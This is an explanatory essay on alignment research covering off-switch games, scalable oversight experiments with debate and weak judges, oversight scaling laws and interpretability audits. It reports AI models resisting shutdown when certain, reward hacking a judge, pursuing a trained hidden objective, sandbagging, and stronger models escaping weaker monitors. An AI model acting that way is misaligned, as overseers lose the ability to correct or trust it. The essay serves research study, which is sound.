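|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.0 | 7.0 | 6.35 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 7.0 | 9.0 | 8.45 | 3.5 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.4 | 4.85 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.5 | 5.0 |

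If the human never errs, waiting for the human's decision is never worse for the AI than acting alone, but the advantage of waiting shrinks to zero as the AI becomes certain. With a human who errs one time in twenty, the AI does better by acting alone once its confidence passes about 97 per cent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed, more realistically, that people err less often when more is at stake, and found the same trade-off. They give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that when the human is not fully rational, the AI will leave the off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

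Designers can't solve this by making the AI as uncertain as possible. An AI that has no idea what people want can't do anything useful for them, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that extra uncertainty reduces an AI's usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from. They recommend giving the AI as much uncertainty as the evidence warrants.

The last column of the table, where the human's decision has no connection with whether the plan is good, matters most for the hard part of alignment. In that case, the AI never does better by waiting for the decision than by taking its best alternative. A reviewer faced with several hundred pages of research that nobody can evaluate may be close to this position. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to humans and AIs who each see only part of the situation. Even a perfectly rational person can then stop a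 good plan because they lack information the AI has, and a superintelligent AI would nearly always have such information. Assistance games therefore need scalable oversight, because the AI has a reason to defer only while human decisions are informative.

### What happens when the AI's model is wrong

The table assumes that the AI's beliefs are accurate. Suppose it is 90 per cent confident and the human errs 5 per cent of the time, but the AI believes the rate is 30 per cent. It will calculate that waiting is worth 5.7 and acting is worth 7, so it will act without waiting for the human, even though waiting is actually worth 8.45.

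Errors about the goal are harder to repair. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) constructed cases in which a mistake in the set of reward functions the AI considers removes its incentive to obey a shutdown command. If none of those reward functions counts a certain harm as bad, the AI cannot infer that people are trying to switch it off because of that harm, and it may attribute their reaction to human error. Carey would rather safety depend on one small, verified component than on designers specifying an entire probability distribution correctly.

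Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised a related objection called the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI's uncertainty about the colour gives it no reason to reconsider the paperclips. More generally, an uncertain AI defers to people because it can still learn from them. Once it has learned all it can, it will act on its best estimate and resist correction, even if the estimate is wrong.

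Defenders of assistance games reply that an AI with a correct model would stop deferring to people only when it really did know better, just as loving parents don't do what a toddler demands in a tantrum. They add that the AI would be patient. With a billion years of future to plan for, it would find it worthwhile to spend a thousand years learning one fact about human values if there were more than a one-in-a-million chance that the fact would double the value of that future. Critics answer that nobody knows how to specify a correct model, and that an AI with a slightly wrong one could no longer be switched off and fixed. Defenders respond that a small mistake seems unlikely to produce an AI that thinks people don't mind being killed, since so much human behaviour and speech is evidence that they do.

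That last response is partly convincing, especially if the AI learns from what people say. Everyday choices alone are poor evidence about the distant futures a superintelligence might bring about, because almost nothing anyone does today affects which of them happens. But the reply about the correct model is weaker than it looks. A guarantee for a perfect model would be reassuring if a nearly perfect one were nearly as safe, but Skalse and Abate's results show that it may not be.

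Assistance games also usually involve one human with one set of preferences. In 2025 the computer scientist Aran Nayebi studied a more general problem, in which several people and AIs exchange messages until they roughly agree about a list of objectives. He proved a lower bound on the communication they need, which grows with the number of participants and the number of objectives, however rational the participants are and however much computing power they have. He also gave procedures that do reach agreement, so alignment on a short list can be feasible. It therefore seems sensible to agree on the few objectives that matter most instead of trying to encode everything people value, although the bound doesn't help anyone choose those objectives.

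### From toy problems to Minecraft

For years, researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, typically with around ten possible goals on a small grid. The AI has to keep track of every goal the human might have and plan for all of them at once, which quickly becomes intractable.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) scaled this up to more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In its version of the building game Minecraft, a person and an assistant build a house together, but only the person has the blueprint. They work on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells with ten block types, including air. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns them both a point, and each wrong one loses them one. An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm mostly learned to do nothing, because its early guesses were usually wrong and lost points. With various adjustments,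 it built at most about 7 per cent of the house.

AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from deciding how to act on that prediction. One neural network predicts which block belongs in each cell, what the human will do next, which actions are promising and how well the task is likely to go. A search procedure borrowed from AlphaZero, the program that mastered Go and chess, uses these predictions to plan ahead. The assistant needs a simulated human to train with, so Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions and tried eight ways of simulating them. Simulations that only maximised reward predicted real people's behaviour badly. The researchers chose one that combines imitating the recorded players with planning.

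With this simulated human, AssistanceZero built about 26 per cent of each house and cut the human's actions from 245 to 179. For comparison, the team trained another assistant to predict builders' actions and then to imitate an expert helper, a process that resembles the early stages of language model training. That assistant built about 3 per cent of each house and saved four actions. Real people also finished their houses in significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. When someone removed one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero often inferred the mistake and removed the other misplaced blocks.

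This is the best evidence that assistance games can work outside toy problems. It also suggests that a human model doesn't have to be perfect, since a model based on five people produced an assistant that helped other people. But mistakes matter little in this task, because a misplaced block loses only one point and the human can remove it. The scoring was also exact because the training program had the blueprint, and nobody has an equivalent for what people want from a superintelligence.

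Laidlaw and colleagues proposed applying the method to language models as future work. The assistant would talk to a simulated user who has a hidden task, and an equally powerful language model with access to the task description would judge the result. The assistant would then get no reward for fooling the user, and asking a good question would often raise its reward. This incentive looks better than the one created by training on human approval. But the judge would have to detect when the work of a model as strong as itself is misleading, so the proposal still faces the problem that debate is meant to solve.

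More recent work makes some games easier to solve. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) studies a robot that helps a person build one of two shapes out of blocks. At a certain point, the next block can go on top or at the side if the person wants an L, but must go at the side if they want the other shape. Suppose the person wants the other shape and places the block at the side, but the robot started out 75 per cent confident that they wanted the L. A robot that uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning calculates that an L-builder would do this half the time, so it raises its estimate for the other shape only from 25 to 40 per cent. It then finishes the L, and the person has no move that would stop it.

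Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot assumes that people choose their actions partly to inform it. Someone who wanted the L would have put the block on top, where it could only mean the L, so the robot infers from a block at the side that the person wants the other shape. They prove that for a certain class of games this reasoning identifies the goal in one step and gives the best strategy for the whole game. However, it relies on another assumption about people, that they are trying to teach. They argue that the robot becomes easier to steer even if that assumption is inaccurate, but they tested it only on a simple block-building task.

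Designers of everyday assistants have made little use of these ideas. *Vision*, a paper presented in October 2026, reports limited progress in building uncertainty into assistants that act on their own initiative. One existing system decides whether to ask or act based on whether it has enough context about the task, but it has no calibrated estimate of what the particular user would prefer.

### Whether pretraining already supplies human values

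These formal models may not be necessary. In an interview with Transformer, Garriga-Alonso said that pretraining on human data produces something that "understands human values fairly innately now". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, goes further, writing that models inherit many humanlike motivations from pretraining. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a set of written principles the company uses in training, depends on the model's understanding of human values, because a principle about being "helpful" can't guide a model that doesn't know what the word means.

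Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that inferring people's goals from their behaviour requires normative assumptions from outside the behavioural data. Human writing can supply them. Novels, advice columns and court judgments describe what somebody wanted, what they did instead and whether it was a mistake. A model that has learned to predict such text can infer that a chess player who lost probably wanted to win. The theorem still holds, because treating what people write about each other as a guide to their goals is itself a normative assumption. But it seems to be a good one, and it works far better than anything designers have written into a reward function by hand.

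Pretraining helps less with cases that human writing doesn't cover. People agree that the chess player wanted to win, but they have no settled view about how to divide the wealth of a vastly richer economy or whether to create new kinds of minds. A model's answers to such questions extend patterns in the text, and nobody can check them against what people would conclude after long reflection. The problem is the same as in the example of Carol's library, although the model has much more data and the new cases are much less familiar.

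A bigger problem is that a model can know what people value without being motivated by it. A successful con artist understands what victims want, often better than their friends do. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting honest and dishonest writers alike, so it has to represent the motives of both, and something else must determine which motives guide its actions. Amodei's claim is about this step from knowing values to acting on them, and it may be partly true, since a model that continues human text will often act as a decent person would. But an accurate answer to an ethical question can't distinguish a model that cares about the answer from one that merely knows it. Transformer notes that research designed to provoke bad behaviour has produced blackmail, deception and cheating. The models' grasp of human values did not prevent this.

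Assistance games are meant to close this gap by making human preferences the AI's only objective. The mathematical models stipulate this objective, but the designer of a large neural network controls only the training process. Training could produce a model that defers because it is uncertain what people want, or one that has merely learned that deferring is rewarded. AssistanceZero has a dedicated output for its predictions about the goal. Language models have no such output, so developers would have to find out from behaviour or internal activity why a model defers.

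## Experiments on weak supervisors and strong models

Superhuman AI does not exist yet, so researchers study how to supervise it by having weaker judges evaluate stronger models. The judge may be a smaller model or a person without the relevant expertise. The researchers choose questions whose correct answers they know, withhold those answers from the judge, and have the strong model answer the questions or argue about them. They then compare the judge's verdicts with the correct answers. This tests assumptions of the debate theorems, such as that real judges can follow an argument and that training finds the honest strategy.

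### A model between novices and experts

In sandwiching, non-specialists work with an AI model and specialists grade the results. The name comes from the model's ability lying between that of the two groups. Ajeya Cotra proposed the design in 2021, and Anthropic first tried it in 2022. In that trial, people answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with a language model that they knew could be wrong. One set of questions came from practice exams in many subjects. The other was about short stories of around 5,000 words, which participants could not finish reading in the five minutes they had per question. Existing answer keys took the place of the specialists.

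| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| The model alone, with the best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People working with the model did better than either did alone, but they were often confidently wrong. When Anthropic pooled the four participants' exam answers, the pooled answers with the maximum confidence, 99 per cent, were right only 81 per cent of the time. The trial was small, and Anthropic had excluded one participant from each group for doing too well without help.

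Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that, on the exam questions, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Part of the gain may have come from participants answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer to the rest. A person and a model can outperform either alone this way without the person catching any of the model's mistakes, but the advantage disappears once the model knows everything the person knows.

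Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which this strategy would be less useful. They gave each of 192 people four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. Its initial answer was right on three of each person's four questions. People scored 55 per cent before talking to the model and 71 per cent afterwards, but accepting its initial answer every time would have scored 75 per cent. When the model was wrong, they still moved towards its answer, about half as far as when it was right.

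Half the participants first read an argument from the model for each of the two answers. This made them more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, but it didn't significantly improve their accuracy overall. Offering a bonus made no significant difference either. In a second study, people who researched the model's answers online became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong.

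The model was weak by current standards and the two arguments were only a rudimentary form of debate, so these results don't show that better methods would fail. They do show that an overseer can look useful without providing much oversight, because trusting a model that is usually right is a reasonable way to answer exam questions but a poor way to find the one answer in four that is wrong.

### Debate in front of human and AI judges

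Early experiments on debate were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had people who knew a long text argue for the right answer to a question about it and for a wrong one. Judges who had not read the whole text did no better with the arguments than without them. The team then added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) and again found no benefit.

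In 2023 Michael and colleagues had more success when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time. In 2024 Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong language models helped weaker judges in the same kind of setting, and that more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. But when Kenton and colleagues gave judges all the information that year, the judges were not consistently more accurate with debate than when they answered directly.

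This difference matters because a debater who can quote a hidden text is partly supplying evidence the judge lacked, whereas people could read a superhuman AI's entire research plan and still be unable to evaluate it.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the judge see everything the debaters saw. One copy of a strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, another copy agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Debate helped in three of the five pairs of models. In those three, the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted was 7 to 10 percentage points lower than when it heard only from the model that wrote them. Debate had no measurable effect in the other two pairs.

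In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked solutions much less often after reading a critique. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but developers could test for both conditions before relying on debate. Rebuttals added no measurable benefit over a single critique. The debate theorems get much of their power from repeated rounds, which these tasks may have been too simple to need.

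Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken view. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite statements about the topic, in three turns of at most 100 words each. Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41 to 58 per cent, while consultancy left it at about 50 per cent. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 46 to 65 per cent.

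This is good evidence that debate can correct people's mistakes, though 58 per cent is not much better than a coin toss and would be a very noisy training signal. The improvement also may not extend to related claims. When the researchers asked about one after the debate, accuracy rose from 51 to 58 per cent, which could easily have been chance.

Debate had mixed results with AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent, though the fall was not quite statistically significant. Adding more AI judges did not significantly improve accuracy. These results are a problem for developers because training can require scoring millions of outputs, and human judges are much too slow to do that.

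Judge accuracy can be a misleading measure of oversight. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, give the example of a judge who believes whatever the AI says. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend, it chose the right one more than 90 per cent of the time, so this judge would score highly while providing no oversight.

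One proposal is to measure how much better an AI does by telling the truth. If a judge gives a true answer a probability of 0.8 when the AI argues for it, and a false answer 0.6 when the AI argues for that, the difference between the natural logarithms of the two probabilities is about 0.29. A positive number means the oversight method rewards honesty. In a small test on 100 school-level mathematics problems, debate did better on this kind of measure than every other method tested.

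### Learning from a weaker teacher

Unlike debate, which is meant to improve the judge's verdict, weak-to-strong generalization is meant to make good use of an imperfect one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the idea in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then trained one copy of a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included, and another copy on the correct answers. The second copy's performance serves as a ceiling, showing roughly what the large model can do with perfect supervision.

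They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − weak teacher's score) ÷ (ceiling − weak teacher's score)

Suppose the small model gets 60 per cent of questions right, the large model trained on its labels gets 75 per cent, and the same large model trained on correct answers gets 80 per cent. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is (75 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60) = 0.75. A large model that copied the small model's answers, mistakes included, would score 0, and one that reached 80 per cent would score 1. The measure counts all mistakes equally, so a PGR of 0.75 doesn't show whether the remaining mistakes are harmless or catastrophic.

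Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family on 22 sets of language tasks, on chess puzzles, and on predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer. The strong students nearly always beat their teachers. On the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap when its teacher was about as capable as GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019. The researchers then rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even when the teacher disagreed. For the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the median share of the performance gap recovered (PGR) from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8.

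This is probably because the large model had already learned most of what it needed in pre-training. It needed the labels only to identify the task, and the small model's mistakes were hard for it to copy. Larger student models repeated those mistakes less often.

On predicting people's preferences, though, students recovered only about a tenth of the gap, and almost never more than a fifth. This was the worst of the three results, on the task closest to how companies align their models. Training for longer didn't solve the problem. When the gap between the models was large, the student improved at first, then got worse as it learned its teacher's mistakes. The researchers could tell when to stop only because they had the correct answers.

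Burns and colleagues describe two ways their experiment may be easier than the real problem. First, a superhuman model would probably have learned a great deal about how people think, so it might imitate human mistakes much more easily than GPT-4 imitated GPT-2's. Second, the pre-training text contains many examples of people doing the experiment's tasks well. Nobody has written examples of superhuman alignment research, so that ability might be harder to bring out with imperfect labels.

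### Training against a weak judge

A judge that does well in a one-off test may do worse once a model trains against it. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that training models to win debates made their judge 4 percentage points more accurate. Training models to persuade the judge without an opponent produced no such improvement.

In a more demanding test, published by Google DeepMind in August 2026 as *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a smaller model as the judge. The judge could solve about 67 per cent of the test problems by itself. In the baseline, the model, called Alice, wrote a solution and the judge decided whether it was right. In the debate version, the same model also played Bob, who criticised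 the solution before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times and each player's reward was its share of the votes, so six votes for Alice gave her 0.75 and Bob 0.25.

Without Bob, Alice's accuracy in mathematics peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell even though the judge kept giving her higher rewards, which is an example of reward hacking. With Bob, her accuracy reached 74.7 per cent and stayed close to that level. A model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent.

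Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered 45 per cent of the performance gap, but this figure is not comparable with Burns and colleagues' PGR because it is measured from the 72.6 per cent that Alice reached without Bob. The baseline in the PGR formula would be the judge's own 67 per cent, which gives a PGR of about 0.76 with Bob and 0.56 without him.

The stable accuracy matters more than the two extra points at the peak. On tasks without known answers, developers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they need a method that doesn't depend on stopping at the right time. Debate also worked with a weaker judge. When the researchers prevented the judge from reasoning at length, letting Alice reply to Bob made up for most of the loss.

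These benefits required careful adjustment. In early runs without a word limit, Bob won almost every debate, whether or not Alice was right. The researchers think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. Their 150-word limit prevented this, but it might also stop Bob from explaining a subtle mistake. In concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, debate training made solutions more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge.

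Another of DeepMind's experiments suggests that the judge was a large part of the problem. When the researchers trained Bob to say whether Alice's solutions were right, he became accurate, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth. The model could evidently learn to recognise mistakes that it had trouble getting a weaker judge to see. If the same is true of people and superhuman AI, making the debaters more capable will not be enough.

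In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post about the work, Brown-Cohen and Kenton defend using an aggressive critic even if it sometimes lies. Users would only see Alice's first answer, so the job of Bob, the critic, is to make it harder for bad answers to do well in training. They also expect current models to score their successors, while people write the rules of the debate and audit the results. This is probably the only practical way to score very long tasks, but each model's trustworthiness would depend partly on that of the model before it.

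### How far a weak overseer can reach

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how the chance of successful oversight changes as the gap grows. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to catch bad behaviour, and a stronger model called Houdini, which tries to get past it. Each model gets an Elo rating for each role, as chess players do. If the Guard's rating is G and Houdini's is H, then

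probability that the Guard wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G) ÷ 400))

The Guard has a 50 per cent chance of winning if its rating equals Houdini's, 24 per cent if Houdini is 200 points ahead, and 9 per cent if Houdini is 400 points ahead.

These ratings describe skill at one particular game. Engels and colleagues also needed a measure of general ability, and used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. They assume that general ability translates into skill at a game in three stages. Below some level g₁, a model is too weak to play, so its skill stays at a minimum. Between g₁ and a higher level g₂, its skill rises in a straight line:

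skill at the game = minimum + α × (general rating − g₁)

Above g₂, the model already plays as well as anyone can, so extra ability no longer helps. For example, two superintelligent players of noughts and crosses would always draw. The slope α matters most for oversight. If α is 0.5, a model that gains 100 points of general ability gains only 50 points at the game. In a simple counting game used to check the idea, language models showed roughly this three-stage pattern.

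They then had models play four games that resemble oversight. The table gives the estimated chance of success when the strongest Houdini is 400 points above the first Guard in general ability. On Chatbot Arena, a model with a 400-point lead wins about 91 per cent of comparisons.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
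| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate looks much safer than the others, but at this gap the judge is predicted to be right barely more than half the time, which is little better than picking a side at random. More encouragingly, on most of the question sets, stronger judges did better while stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, by contrast, greater general ability helped the attacker more than the Guard.

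All four figures are extrapolated from straight lines fitted to the results, and they assume that developers use the best number of steps in nested oversight. In each step, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. The optimists' hope for a gradual transition depends on something like this process.

Suppose both slopes are 1, and the final Houdini is 500 points above the first Guard in general ability but 300 points above it at the game. Overseeing is then the easier role, because a Guard would be 200 points ahead at the game of a Houdini with the same general ability. With n steps, Houdini leads by 500 ÷ n − 200 points at each step, and the Guards have to win every time.

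| Steps | Houdini's lead at each step | Guard's chance at each step | Chance of winning every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 points | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 50 points | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | −33 points | 55% | 16% |

Smaller steps are easier, but each extra step is another chance to fail. Two steps are best here, though they help only slightly. If the Guard had no built-in advantage, so that Houdini was 500 points ahead at the game as well, a single step would succeed about 5 per cent of the time and two steps less than 4 per cent. Under the same model, nesting can raise the chance of success from about 5 to about 95 per cent in settings that favour the Guard strongly enough.

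Safe nested oversight therefore requires both gradual progress and overseers with a substantial advantage over the systems they oversee at each step. Burns and colleagues found something similar when they passed labels through models of increasing size. This helped a lot on chess puzzles, slightly on language tasks, and not at all on predicting people's preferences.

Even a high success rate may not be enough if developers have to repeat the process. If each new generation of AI had an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a permanent loss of control, the chance of avoiding such a loss would fall below half by the seventh generation.

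The exact numbers deserve little weight because the games are simple, Chatbot Arena measures people's preferences as well as ability, and multiplying the chances assumes that failures at different steps are independent. A flaw the first overseer missed could pass to every later model, or a later overseer could catch it. But the calculation gives developers something specific to measure: whether greater ability helps the overseer or the overseen system more.

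### How the experiments differ from the real problem

The strong model in these experiments may know more than its judge, but it still works on problems that people can solve or check. The two models are also often similar. Kenton and colleagues note that their judge and strong model had similar designs and training data, so the two probably resemble each other far more than people would resemble a superhuman AI.

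The models are also usually not trying to deceive anyone for reasons of their own. When an experiment needs a dishonest model, researchers tell one to argue for a false answer or play a villain. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on models imitating misaligned behaviour reasonably well. DeepMind's team told Alice to give wrong answers and found that training soon overrode the instruction, but called this a relatively mild test. Brown-Cohen and Kenton assume that, when training begins, the debaters are not misaligned enough to collude against the judge.

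Another gap is fuzzy tasks, which are harder to score than the mathematics, programming and multiple-choice questions that most of these experiments use. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike reports that Anthropic's researchers focused their scalable oversight work on hard fuzzy tasks for a good part of 2025 and made little progress. They don't know why. Their best guess is that reasoning doesn't help much on the fuzzy tasks for which they have reliable labels, so methods that work by improving a model's reasoning add little.

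If that guess is right, the failure may reflect the available test questions more than the methods. Either way, researchers lack good evidence on the tasks that matter most for alignment. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training with a small model and a small judge on fuzzy tasks, and using a more powerful model's verdicts in place of the truth. This would make experiments possible, but the more powerful model could share the smaller ones' mistakes.

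There is also little public evidence from practice. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* observed in October 2026 that there was no documented case of a leading AI company using these protocols in production. Companies may use related techniques privately, since they don't publish all their training methods and Irving describes some version of scalable oversight as part of their strategy. But outsiders can't learn from undocumented use, and the strongest published result for debate training still comes from mathematics problems with known answers.

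## Experiments on reading a model's internal workings

Interpretability researchers examine the numbers a model computes while producing its text, whereas debate and weak-to-strong generalization work with the text itself. Reviewers could therefore, in principle, use interpretability to detect a deceptive research plan that they can't follow, but only if the numbers contain signs of deception that researchers can recognise.

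### From activations to circuits

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer of the network reads from and adds to. Attention layers move information from one token to another. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process the information at each token, using thousands of units called neurons. A neuron's activation is the number it computes for a particular token.

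Developers can record all of a model's activations, but working out what they mean is hard. In one early image model, a neuron responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The leading explanation has been superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. On this view, the meaningful units are patterns of activity across many neurons, called features, and each feature stands for one concept.

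A probe looks for one property that researchers have chosen in advance. They collect examples in which they know whether the property is present, such as honest and dishonest answers, and fit a weight to each activation. The probe then reports

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−s), where s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The x's are activations, the w's are the fitted weights and b is a constant. If the activations are 2, −1 and 0.5, the weights are 1.5, 0.5 and −2, and the constant is −0.5, then s is 1 and the probe gives a 73 per cent probability that the answer is dishonest. Real probes do the same arithmetic with thousands of activations.

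A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of features. It learns this dictionary during training, without labelled examples. The training penalises errors in the rebuilt activations and the total strength of the features used.

If a model had only two neurons, the dictionary might list "car" as (1, 0), "cat" as (0, 1) and "Texas" as (0.6, 0.8). Activations of (0.6, 0.8) could then mean Texas at strength 1, or car at 0.6 together with cat at 0.8. Both fit perfectly, but the autoencoder selects Texas because its total strength is 1, compared with 1.4 for car and cat. This is a reasonable guess, though the model might be representing a car and a cat. People or other AI models then label each feature by reading the passages that activate it most.

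Neither tool shows how one feature leads to another, but *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that does. Researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to imitate the model's MLP layers. They then substitute it for those layers, which gives a more readable replacement model. For one prompt and one output token, they calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one by multiplying the earlier feature's strength by the weight of the connection. The resulting attribution graph can have millions of connections, so software keeps only the parts that most influence the output.

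### How Claude got from Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered Austin. It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or memorised a link between the two cities.

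The graph showed both routes. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated features that make the model more likely to name a capital. Together these activated features that promote the word "Austin". The graph also showed direct connections from Dallas to Austin.

Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers checked it by intervening in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote naming a capital, it gave an answer that wasn't a capital. They then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered Sacramento. This is strong evidence that it used the state as an intermediate step.

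Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even for those they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms. The largest transcoder for Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent, which the graphs include as error nodes that nobody can interpret. Ameisen and colleagues ran a replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model without correcting the replacement's errors. On a test set that left out the easiest predictions, its most likely next token matched the original model's half the time.

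Making a graph small enough to read leaves out still more. Ameisen and colleagues measured completeness, which is roughly the share of the important inputs to a graph's nodes that come from features in the graph and not from errors or deleted nodes. These are their figures for a prompt about an acronym:

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

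The original method also took attention as given, so it could show that information had moved from one token to another but not why. Anthropic's researchers acknowledged from the start that this made the graphs useless for many prompts, and later developed a way to trace attention.

One example comes close to how interpretability would be used for safety. A user asked Claude to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and suggested that the answer was 4. Claude's written working looked like a calculation, but the graph of its internal steps showed it reasoning backwards from 4 to an intermediate value of 0.8. An auditor reading only the text would have missed this. However, the graph couldn't show why Claude relied on the user's hint, and the researchers had begun with a clear guess about what they would find.

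It is also unclear how far findings about one model apply to others. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude often plans rhymes. After a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude wrote the next line. Steering those features changed the final word, but only when the researchers intervened at the line break. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) looked for this mechanism in four much smaller open models and did not find it. Replacing all the activity at the line break with activity from a poem with a different rhyme changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced. Small models may not plan. But Jacopin reproduced the shape of the steering graph from the Claude study without finding the mechanism behind it, so a graph of that shape is weak evidence of planning.

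### Searching for a planted flaw

The Dallas and rhyming studies started from behaviour that anyone could see. In an auditing game, investigators search for a flaw that someone has deliberately trained into a model. This is closer to what a company would need to do before deploying a model.

In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective of exploiting biases in reward models, the networks that stand in for human raters during training. Its training data included a fictional study describing these biases, including a preference for recipes that contain chocolate and for poems followed by a verse about the poem itself. The researchers trained the model to act on some of the biases and penalised it for mentioning them. It then began to act on other biases that it had only read about.

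Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, adversarial prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and it failed. Deeper access helped, but every successful team could search the training data, so the experiment does not show how much interpretability added.

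Lindsey and colleagues then traced circuits in the same model. One feature, which normally responded to text about the fictional study, was active in all 100 short conversations tested, whatever their subject, but in only one case when the same questions appeared without conversation formatting. Suppressing the features related to the biases cut the probability of an added verse from about 48 to 12 per cent. After a question about law schools, the model urged the user to vote or to call the emergency services in 98 per cent of continuations. Suppressing the same features reduced this to 6 per cent.

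An auditor would hope to find a motive like this, active in every conversation and affecting what the model does. However, the researchers already knew the objective, and the fictional study made the feature easy to label. A goal that arose by accident would not come with documents describing it. The motive also explained only part of the model's behavior, since the habit of recommending chocolate ran mainly through separate connections, which seem to have become automatic during training.

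*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a game with a more determined opponent. A red team trained five models, some of them to sandbag (deliberately do badly on a test), and tried to defeat the blue team's detection methods. To win, the blue team had to be at least 90 per cent confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging and no more than 50 per cent confident that any other model was, with evidence that a referee could follow.

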